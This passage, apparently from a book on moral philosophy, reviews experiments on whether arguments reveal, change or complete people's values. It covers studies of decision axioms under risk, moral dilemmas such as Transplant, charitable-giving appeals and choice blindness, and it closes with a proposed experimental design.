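Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968) gave people choices in which they tended to violate several axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. They often wanted to correct violations of transitivity, the axiom that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, gave 29 people versions of Allais's choices, showed them arguments for the answers they had not given, and asked again. The most common response was still to violate Savage's axiom.

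The sample was tiny and the choices were hypothetical. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) points out a gap in the design of both experiments. The experimenters argued about what to do in a particular problem without first asking people whether they wanted to follow the axiom in general. A person who then changed her answer might have been applying a principle she already accepted, or might have been embarrassed to disagree with an expert on decision-making.

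### Asking people to choose the principle first

Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and first offered them rules for choosing between lotteries. For each rule, a participant could let it make a later choice for her or make that choice herself. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, and she knew only that the prizes ran from $0 to $30. For example, if she accepted transitivity and later chose A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C for her. The experimenters paid each participant according to one randomly selected decision, which could be one made by a rule.

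The rules included six axioms:

- *Transitivity*, as above.
- *Irrelevant alternatives*: if you would choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B.
- *Dominance*: choose the lottery that gives you the better chance of winning more than any given amount.
- *Independence*, as above.
- *Branch independence*: if two lotteries have a part in common, replacing that part with something else in both should not change which you prefer. Allais's choices break this axiom directly.
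- *Consistency*: if you choose A over B once, always choose A over B.

Each axiom had a control rule that recommended the opposite. The control for transitivity was that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should choose C over A. A participant who wanted to please the experimenter, or to avoid making decisions, would have had much the same reason to accept a control rule as to accept an axiom. The experiment also included six meaningless rules, which made it harder to notice that the axioms and controls came in pairs.

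Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of them taken from earlier studies in which people had broken the axioms. Finally, the experimenters showed them each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. Each conflict came with a neutrally worded explanation of why the choices broke the rule and which choices would have followed it. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

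| Axiom | Accepted it | Accepted its opposite | Broke it at least once, among those who accepted it | Conflicts resolved by changing choices | Conflicts resolved by dropping the axiom | Conflicts left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 12% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 90% | 9% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 11% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
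| Independence | 83% | 14% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 15% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 85% | 5% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |

(In the remaining conflicts, people changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule. The axioms had different numbers of questions, so the violation rates are not comparable.)

People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of the 468 conflicts, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict alone in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the original choices in the 47% as mistakes, because people had more information when they revised them. They suspect that people left many of the other conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In another version of the experiment, where people had to pay $1 to decline a rule and choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts alone at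 their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

Accepting an axiom did not make people more likely to follow it. Those who accepted one broke it 30% of the time, and those who declined it broke it 24% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This counts against the view that the axioms describe something participants already cared about, since people's values normally affect what they do before anyone points out a conflict. But the mother also cared about equal treatment on all those Friday nights, and people may fail to follow a rule because they do not notice that it applies.

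### How much the control rules rule out

People dropped the control rules more readily. In 124 conflicts with a control rule, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 20% and dropped the rule in 35%. Participants who had accepted both an axiom and its opposite also favored the axiom, changing their choices to fit it in 40% of conflicts but to fit its opposite in only 19%. So the difference is not just due to unusual people accepting strange rules.

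The 20% is still striking, because these people changed their choices to follow a rule that hardly anyone would defend. Unless they saw some merit in it, they were being obedient, making their choices consistent for the sake of consistency, or pressing buttons at random. Some of those who changed their choices to fit the real axioms were presumably doing the same.

For the independence axiom, that may explain nearly all the revisions. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this axiom again online with 500 people, of whom 75% accepted it and 25% accepted its opposite. When choices conflicted with the axiom, people changed them to fit it 31% of the time, and the rate was the same for conflicts with its opposite. Online participants are less attentive, which could hide a real difference, but this experiment gives no evidence that people revised their choices because they found the axiom compelling, as Savage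 had.

The participants also took a test in which each question had a tempting wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the independence principle about twice as often as they dropped the principle (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average did each about equally often. If people revised because they had thought the matter through, we would expect high scorers to favor the principle more than low scorers did. But the result is only a correlation, and low scorers may have made more choices that they were glad to correct.

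Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data in *Reconsidering mistakes*. They reproduced the published figures exactly, but objected that the original analysis treated several decisions by one person as if they came from different people, and gave extra weight to those with the most conflicts. After correcting for both problems, they found that people were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. For the consistency axiom, so few people had accepted the opposite rule that there was almost nobody to compare.

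They then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. This time 78% accepted the axiom, but 51% accepted its opposite. On average, people who had accepted and broken the axiom corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the laboratory, the figures had been 71% and 17%. The effect is real for this axiom, but much smaller among people answering quickly at home.

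Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on the other axioms. People may reject independence on reflection, or they may find it too complicated to see that they have broken it. They would leave their choices alone in either case, but the two explanations have opposite implications for the claim that arguments reveal what people are committed to. People who reject independence have no commitment to it for an argument to reveal, but those who accept it and cannot follow the explanation do have one, which the experimenters failed to reveal.

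### Arguments on both sides

Humphrey and Kruse, in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom Now?* (2024), repeated Slovic and Tversky's experiment with 147 people and real money. The 60 people who broke the axiom at first read an argument in Savage's favour, and the 87 who had followed the axiom read Allais's case for breaking it. Everyone then chose again.

Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people who had broken the axiom to follow it, and 33 of the 87 who had followed it stopped doing so after reading Allais's. The number of people breaking it went from 60 to 61. Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais was right, and that it can be reasonable to break the axiom.

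More than half of the participants gave the same kind of answer both times, 54 following the axiom throughout and 28 breaking it throughout, so the experiment does not show that people follow whichever argument they hear. Some of the rest would probably have changed their answers without reading anything. In the Ohio experiment, nearly half of those who had accepted the consistency axiom later broke it. Humphrey and Kruse had no group that chose twice without reading the arguments, so we cannot tell how much of the change the arguments caused. If they caused most of it, many participants probably had no settled view about such gambles, and the arguments completed their preferences rather than revealing them.

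Some people had broken the axiom in the direction opposite to Allais's, by taking the risk in the first pair and choosing the safer option in the second. Most of them changed their choices to fit the axiom after reading Savage's argument, which is closer to what Savage would have predicted. Nobody seems to have thought of a good reason for their original choices, and a choice is easier to treat as a mistake when there is no good reason for it.

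### Removing the control rules

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd control rules had made the real axioms look better than they were. They offered 237 people in Bonn four axioms without controls and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. Acceptance ranged from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence, which 82% had accepted in the Ohio experiment. The two experiments also used different explanations of the axioms, so the control rules may not account for the whole gap.

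Some lotteries were chosen to give people a reason to break the axioms. In one pair, both lotteries offered a 20% chance of €30, but the first also offered a 42% chance of €9 and the second only a 38% chance. The first is better by the dominance axiom. But a single random number determined both payouts, and for a fifth of the possible numbers the first lottery paid nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who expected to regret missing the €30 might prefer the second lottery and not consider this a mistake.

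At the end, participants reviewed all their decisions about an axiom at once, including those that had caused no conflict. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting it and still breaking it. In most cases people had not broken the axiom, and some cases fitted neither description. Of the violations that fitted one of the two, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

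The two experiments mostly answer different questions, so this result conflicts less with the Ohio results than it seems to. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked at what people do when they break an axiom they have accepted. The 70% also includes people who never accepted the axiom, and their choices are evidence of how popular it is, not of whether people correct themselves. When Herweg and colleagues counted only participants who had accepted the axiom at the start, the share of clear violations that were intentional fell to 13% for dominance and about 45% for transitivity and consistency. It was 63% for branch independence, though too few cases were left to be confident that intentional violations outnumber mistakes.

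The restricted figures are the relevant ones for whether arguments reveal commitments. They suggest that people who have accepted an axiom sometimes correct their choices to fit it and sometimes decide that they did not want the axiom after all. Which response they choose depends heavily on the axiom.

Other experimenters never mention an axiom. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked people about investing for retirement, describing the same options in different ways. When people saw that their answers differed, they tended to revise them in the direction that independence recommends. Herweg and colleagues also cite several studies in which people only got a chance to reconsider, and their choices generally moved closer to expected utility theory. Deference to a stated principle cannot explain these changes. But if nobody has asked a person which principle she accepts, her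 changed answer does not show that she was applying one.

### What a corrected choice is evidence of

Suppose a student accepts transitivity, makes choices that violate it twenty minutes later, and changes a choice when she sees the conflict. This is close to the narrow version of the claim that arguments reveal values, which says that her values include whatever follows from principles she already accepts. If she rejects transitivity instead, she is reasoning from an unwelcome implication back to a premise, which Harman thought was equally open to her.

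The student might change her choice or drop the rule only because she dislikes looking inconsistent, as many people do, or because she guesses which response the experimenter wants. The control rules show that participants, at least in the laboratory, were not just obeying whatever rule was on the screen. They are less useful for ruling out a wish to look sensible, because a student with that wish would also fit her choices to transitivity but not to its absurd opposite. A better test would include rules that sound wise but have serious drawbacks. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest adding rules of thumb that are right most of the time, which would partly do this.

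One of their online participants noticed that the choices in conflict with the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and changed them all to follow the rule. A person who found two lotteries almost impossible to rank may not have had a preference for the rule to correct. She may instead have used the rule to form one, much as the brother used his cousin's argument about nursing.

### Why moral principles are harder to test

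Savage could satisfy independence by taking the safe option in both pairs or the risky option in both, and he had to consult his own tastes to decide which. But a moral principle usually recommends a particular act, so a person who accepts it may have to stop wanting something else.

People can also agree more easily that someone has broken an axiom than that someone has broken a moral principle. The experimenters could point to two answers on a screen, and a participant who understood the rule could not deny that they conflicted. The landlord, by contrast, could accept that nobody should profit from another person's misfortune and still deny that his late fees do so.

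The student risks at most $30 by changing her mind, while the woman deciding how much she owes to strangers might have to give away most of her savings. People may therefore be quicker to drop a moral principle than an axiom. But they may be slower, because they have often held their moral principles for years, while the participants had only just seen the axioms, which were presented as coloured circles.

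Experiments on moral views cannot easily use reversed principles as control rules. Nobody would defend the reverse of transitivity, but many thoughtful people disagree with Giovanni and believe there is a moral difference between the drowning child and the distant one.

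## Experiments on what moral arguments do to moral views

Most experiments on moral views compare people who have been given an argument or an imaginary case with people who have not. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested whether one case could weaken people's belief that, when lives are at stake, you should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. Earlier research had found that most people strongly agree with this principle.

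In the case, called Transplant, a surgeon could kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. Nearly everyone thinks this would be wrong. Some participants judged it at the end of a series of six short stories, and the rest read a similar series without it. Everyone then marked how far they agreed with the principle on a slider with no numbers, which made their answers hard to remember. About six hours later, those who came back marked it again.

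Of the 195 people who started, 67 came back. Those who had read Transplant agreed with the principle less than the others, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 six hours later. (A standard deviation measures how spread out the ratings are, and psychologists conventionally call differences of this size medium to large.) The pattern was the same in a second experiment, which 117 people completed. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had not read Transplant would rate the principle higher about 82% of the time at first and 80% after the delay. For participants who gave no rating until after the delay, and so had no earlier rating to stay consistent with, the figure was 67%.

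Horne and colleagues left participants to notice the conflict themselves rather than trying to persuade them, so a speaker's charm or authority cannot explain the result. A passing mood would probably have faded within six hours. But six hours is a short time for testing whether a change in a moral view lasts, and most participants did not return for the follow-up. Participants also did not rate the principle before reading the stories, so the fall in ratings is a difference between two groups rather than an observed change in any individual.

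The case may have revealed that people already cared about something besides the number of lives saved. It may also have led them to state their view more accurately. Lerner (2013) cites research showing that people often endorse false generalisations such as "All ducks lay eggs", although drakes do not. Someone who agrees that you should *always* save the most lives may likewise mean that you usually should. Horne and colleagues accept that some participants may not have had killing an innocent person in mind, though they think most did. A person who held the principle without exceptions and then gave it up would have changed her view. To tell these people apart, researchers would have to ask them, before presenting the case, whether the principle permits killing.

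### How much moral views move without an argument

People also change their answers when nobody has shown them anything new. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all British, to judge six dilemmas in which one death would save several other people. About a week later, they judged the same dilemmas again with the characters' names changed. On average, 49% of the ratings, given on a seven-point scale, had changed, and 14% had crossed the midpoint, meaning that the person had switched between thinking the character should act and thinking he should not.

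Of the six dilemmas, Transplant had the most stable ratings, with 30% changing and 8% crossing the midpoint. For a dilemma about diverting poisonous gas from five workers to one, 56% changed and 20% crossed the midpoint. This supports the view that most people have a settled verdict on the surgeon before the experiment, so they give up a general principle that conflicts with it.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked for a third set of judgements, which 241 people gave, to check whether participants had changed their minds for good reasons, perhaps after talking to friends. A person who changes her mind for a reason should usually stick to her new view. But people who had changed their judgements between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing them in the third as people who hadn't. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change,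 although one would expect them to respond more to reasons.

Both checks are indirect. Someone can change her mind for a good reason and then find a better one, and open-minded people may have thought such questions through long ago. Still, reasons do not easily explain the pattern. A simpler explanation is that many people had no settled answer.

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren 2020), an earlier report on the same participants, compares them with 127 people who had answered a general moral questionnaire twice, two and a half years apart. Depending on the topic, 44% to 51% of those people's answers had changed, and 13% to 20% had crossed the midpoint. The comparison is rough because the questions were different. But if moral views drifted steadily, they should change far more in two and a half years than in a week. The amounts of change were similar, which suggests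 that people often waver around a position without leaving it. Anyone who attributes every change after an argument to the argument will therefore overestimate how much arguments change people's views.

### Arguments for giving money away

The fundraiser who argued with Giovanni was using a version of Peter Singer's 1972 argument about a drowning child. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, including Singer, tested a similar argument on American adults in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020). Their version added that evolution may explain why people favour nearby victims, which casts doubt on that preference. Participants received the argument, a photograph and description of a child in need, both, or neither. All had a chance of winning $100 and said how much they would donate if they won. The analysis covered 975 people.

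| What participants saw | Average pledge | Share who pledged anything |
|---|---|---|
| Neither appeal | $35.66 | 81% |
| Argument | $41.83 | 84% |
| Child's photograph and story | $45.51 | 87% |
| Argument, then child | $47.40 | 83% |
| Child, then argument | $43.94 | 87% |

The argument raised the average pledge by about $6. The evidence for this effect is modest. The increase was statistically significant in a one-sided test, but the 95% confidence interval just included zero. The order of the two appeals made no clear difference.

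After making their pledges, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had a moral responsibility to help children in severe poverty. The average was 3.34 among those who read only the argument and 3.28 among those who read nothing. An argument that reveals a duty should make people more likely to say they have it. If these readers gave more, they may have been acting on a responsibility they already recognised, or responding to the feeling that someone expected them to give. Lindauer and colleagues reply that a donation request is supposed to put pressure on people. That is a fair reply if the aim is to raise money, but pressure can increase donations without revealing the donor's values.

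Attention is another possible explanation. Henkel, in *Giving from Cues*, found that drawing people's attention to global needs increased their donations to an international cause, while drawing it to local needs reduced them. A reminder can bring out a value that someone already has. But because the two reminders had opposite effects, two fundraisers could each remind the same woman of something she values and get different donations, without either reminder settling how she should weigh the two values.

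Eric Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May found weaker effects of arguments in four online experiments. A story about a child whom donations had helped raised giving by about $1 out of a possible $10. A philosophical argument on its own improved people's stated attitudes to charity but did not detectably increase their donations, which is roughly the reverse of what Lindauer and colleagues found.

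Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman then held a contest for an argument that would increase donations. The winner, by Singer and Lindauer, raised the average donation from about $2.60 to about $4. They point out that $25 can prevent a child in a poor country from going blind, and ask what readers would pay to save their own child's sight. They argue that many would pay $25,000 or more if they could, and so should pay $25 for the other child unless that child's suffering matters less than a thousandth as much. This argument does not need an exact ratio, unlike the speaker's argument that the woman with the savings should multiply. A reader who has never decided how much strangers matter may still be sure that it is more than a thousandth as much as her own child. For that reader the argument plausibly reveals a value she already had, although she may also be responding to the emotional force of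 imagining a blind child.

The more recent *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath, 2025) found that a Singer-style argument did raise donations, though a recipient's own story raised them most. Figures about the results of giving poor people cash also raised them. The researchers then gave some participants figures for a highly effective programme and others figures for one that barely helped, and both groups donated about the same amount. Apparently, then, the figures did not raise donations by showing that the money would do a lot of good. The researchers did not run a similar test on the argument, such as giving some participants a version with an obvious gap in its reasoning. That would show whether readers were following the steps or only reacting to the subject.

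In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene gave people either a strong or a weak argument that a case of consensual incest was acceptable. The strong argument persuaded more people if they had to spend time thinking about it. That result would support the view that people can recognise good moral arguments. But other researchers later repeated the work in two preregistered studies, and the Princeton researchers discussed below cite those studies as evidence that intuition drives moral judgement instead.

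### Classes on eating meat and other controversies

Donations made minutes after an appeal are weak evidence of whether an argument has a lasting effect. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, and tracked their purchases at campus restaurants. Each group read an article and discussed the topic for 50 minutes, with the option of watching a related video. Later, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

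The researchers also had 13,642 food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of about $5 or more, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In a follow-up with three more classes, agreement rose from 37% to 54%, and the share of these larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42%. Half of those students also watched a film with footage of factory farms, but it made no detectable difference to their opinions.

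These results are the best support so far for the claim that moral arguments reveal values, because the students' opinions and behaviour changed together. The follow-up used an argument by the philosopher James Rachels, which starts from the premise that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason. Most students probably accepted this before they arrived. Like the man who had eaten meat for forty years, some may have believed that needless suffering was wrong without applying that belief to what they ate.

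But nobody recorded whether the students who changed were the ones who already held the premise. They had spent nearly an hour discussing meat with classmates and a teaching assistant, and some may have ordered the salad to avoid looking callous. People can also eat less meat for reasons unrelated to cruelty. In a separate experiment, Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante reduced students' meat purchases with a talk about climate change and health, and the reduction lasted for three years. A fall in purchases is therefore good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show which value the students were acting on.

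In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (2023), Oktar, Lerner and colleagues compared 137 students taking a semester of moral philosophy at Princeton with 62 who were not taking it. At the start and end of the semester, students rated the morality of twelve practices, such as abortion, eating meat and buying luxuries instead of donating to charity. On a seven-point scale, the philosophy students' ratings changed by about a quarter of a point more than the others', regardless of direction, and were more likely to cross the midpoint. Views changed most on meat and luxuries and hardly at all on abortion.

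The students chose their own courses, so the two groups may have differed from the start, although the researchers found no systematic differences in their initial views or in their answers to questions about how they think. It is not very likely that the students were copying their teacher, because he kept his opinions private and disagreed with some of the changes in their views. The students also agreed with one another less about meat and luxuries at the end than at the start, so they had not just adopted a common view.

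Oktar and colleagues think the course worked by making students doubt their intuitions. Students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more, while those who came to rely more on deliberation became more confident but no more likely to change their views. If they are right about how the course worked, a student who has stopped trusting her immediate reaction to a case is like Nadia after she stopped treating her reactions as evidence. If the student already thought that gut feelings were unreliable, the course may have shown her what her own standards required. If the course gave her that opinion, it changed the standards by which she judges arguments, and only the open-ended version of the claim would cover her new views.

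The link with intuition is weak, however. Each one-point fall in reliance on intuition went with only 0.04 of a point more change in a student's views. Reliance on intuition fell by 0.23 of a point more among the philosophy students than in the other group, which by a rough calculation accounts for about 0.01 of their extra 0.26 points of change. The link was stronger among the philosophy students, and crude self-ratings may make it look weaker than it is, but most of the course's effect on views still needs another explanation. Half of the philosophy students did exercises about how intuition can mislead people, but these had little detectable effect.

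### The order and wording of cases

An experimenter who wants to weaken people's support for the principle about saving the most lives can show them Transplant, but a different case might strengthen it. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that even the order of familiar cases can affect which principles philosophers accept. They asked more than 300 philosophers, and larger groups of other people, to judge several pairs of cases. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other, the bystander can push a man into its path to stop it.

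People who judged the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two cases alike. The philosophers among them then said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, the view that it can be permissible to cause a death as a side effect of saving others, but not to use someone's death as a means of saving them. Those who had judged the diverting case first were more likely to accept it. Each philosopher could say that her principle fitted her verdicts, but the order of the cases had influenced both. In a later experiment, the effects of order were no smaller when philosophers were told to pause and reflect, or among those who said they already had a stable opinion.

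This is direct evidence that the order of cases affects which principle people endorse, at least over a few minutes, among people who know the subject well. It counts against assuming that the principle a philosopher endorses that day is the one she held all along. But nobody asked the same philosophers again a month later, and the effect might have faded by then. The experiment also tested the effect of cases, not of full arguments with replies.

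Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, varied the wording of moral cases. In one, Carl can make a loud noise to divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that he should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others rated the same claim, but with an ending that said the fisherman would be killed. Across five scenarios, the wording affected the judgments of both laypeople and moral philosophers. In the shark case, it clearly affected only laypeople. The only scenario that showed a clear effect on philosophers by itself was one that described the same outcomes as either gains or losses.

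A reader replied that intuitions about such cases are useful because they reveal people's commitments. One of the two researchers answered that biases would then often stop people from discovering their commitments. If so, a philosopher might be in Ruth's position, holding a view about the shark but failing to recognize it because of the wording.

*Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 people in total, in which the act people judged more moral of two could depend on how they were asked. Someone might score one act higher when she rates them separately but pick the other when she compares them. One method may bring out her real ranking while the other distorts it. But if there is no independent reason to trust one method more, it is more natural to think that she had no ranking until somebody asked for one.

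### Defending an answer one did not give

When people say after an argument that they had agreed with its conclusion all along, there is rarely a record to check. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg created one by giving 160 people in Sweden a paper survey of moral opinions. Some questions were about general principles and others about current controversies. When participants turned the page, a hidden layer of paper came away, which reversed the meaning of two statements but left the answers in place. Someone who had agreed that the government should be allowed to monitor emails might then appear to have agreed that it should not.

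The experimenters then asked the participants to explain their answers. Of the 160 participants, 69% failed to notice at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes before. Some may have noticed but been too polite to say so, or assumed they had misread the question the first time. Participants also had good reason to trust a page in their own handwriting. And a person might have had no firm view on email monitoring, in which case her first answer was not a good record of her values either.

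Strandberg and other colleagues later tested whether the effect lasts, using political questions. The experimenters secretly reversed people's answers. When these people rated the same questions again, they moved towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among those who had also given reasons for the false answer. A second experiment produced the same results.

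In these cases the person was wrong to claim that she was defending her existing view, and nobody had shown her a good argument. She had come up with reasons herself to explain an opinion she had never expressed, and doing so moved her further. The procedure either changed a firm opinion she already had or gave her an opinion where she had no firm one. The experiments show that a person whose opinion has changed can be sincere and articulate but wrong about what she used to think, and that her new opinion can last well beyond the conversation. They do not show that good moral arguments work the same way.

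### An experiment that could separate the descriptions

None of these studies was designed to test whether arguments reveal, change or complete people's values. To test this, researchers could ask people how much of a $100 prize they would give to distant strangers. Before presenting any arguments, they would ask each participant twice, a few weeks apart, to measure how much her answer varies without them. They would also collect evidence about the values behind her answer, such as her past donations and her judgements about cases that the arguments will not mention.

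Participants would then say which methods of persuasion they would accept. A woman might accept imaginary cases and statistics but refuse to look at photographs chosen to upset her. She should choose before she knows which conclusion the arguments favour, so that she is not just protecting the answer she prefers. The experimenters would use only the methods she had accepted, since a change she would have refused is poor evidence of what she valued.

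Next, everyone would hear the strongest arguments on both sides, with a random half hearing the case for giving first and the others hearing the case against. A further group would hear no arguments, and another would hear versions with a serious flaw in the reasoning, to test whether people were responding to the steps. The experimenters would ask the question again after a week and after six months. The three descriptions predict different results:

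| If the arguments | Before them, participants | Afterwards, participants |
|---|---|---|
| revealed a value | already show the value in their conduct or in other judgements | reach the conclusion it supports in either order, and keep it |
| changed a value | firmly hold a value that conflicts with the conclusion | give up that value, even when they are no longer in the conversation |
| completed a value | waver or have no answer, and hold nothing that settles it | may settle on different answers in different orders, without giving up anything firm |

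Asking so many questions could affect the results. People who have just described themselves as generous may give more to live up to that description, and Strandberg's participants became attached to opinions by explaining them. The experimenters could check for this by questioning some participants only at the end, as Horne and colleagues did with participants who did not rate the principle until after the delay.

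Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing the averages of separate groups cannot by itself show how widespread the effects of wording are. If one group's average is a point higher on a seven-point scale, everyone may have moved by one point, or one person in six may have moved by six. They therefore showed the same people both wordings. This is harder with the order of arguments, because someone who has heard the case for giving can no longer hear the case against it first. The experimenters could instead test the same people on several unrelated moral questions, varying which side goes first. If a participant sided with the first speaker on nearly all of them, it would be reasonable to doubt that her answer about the $100 existed before she heard the arguments.
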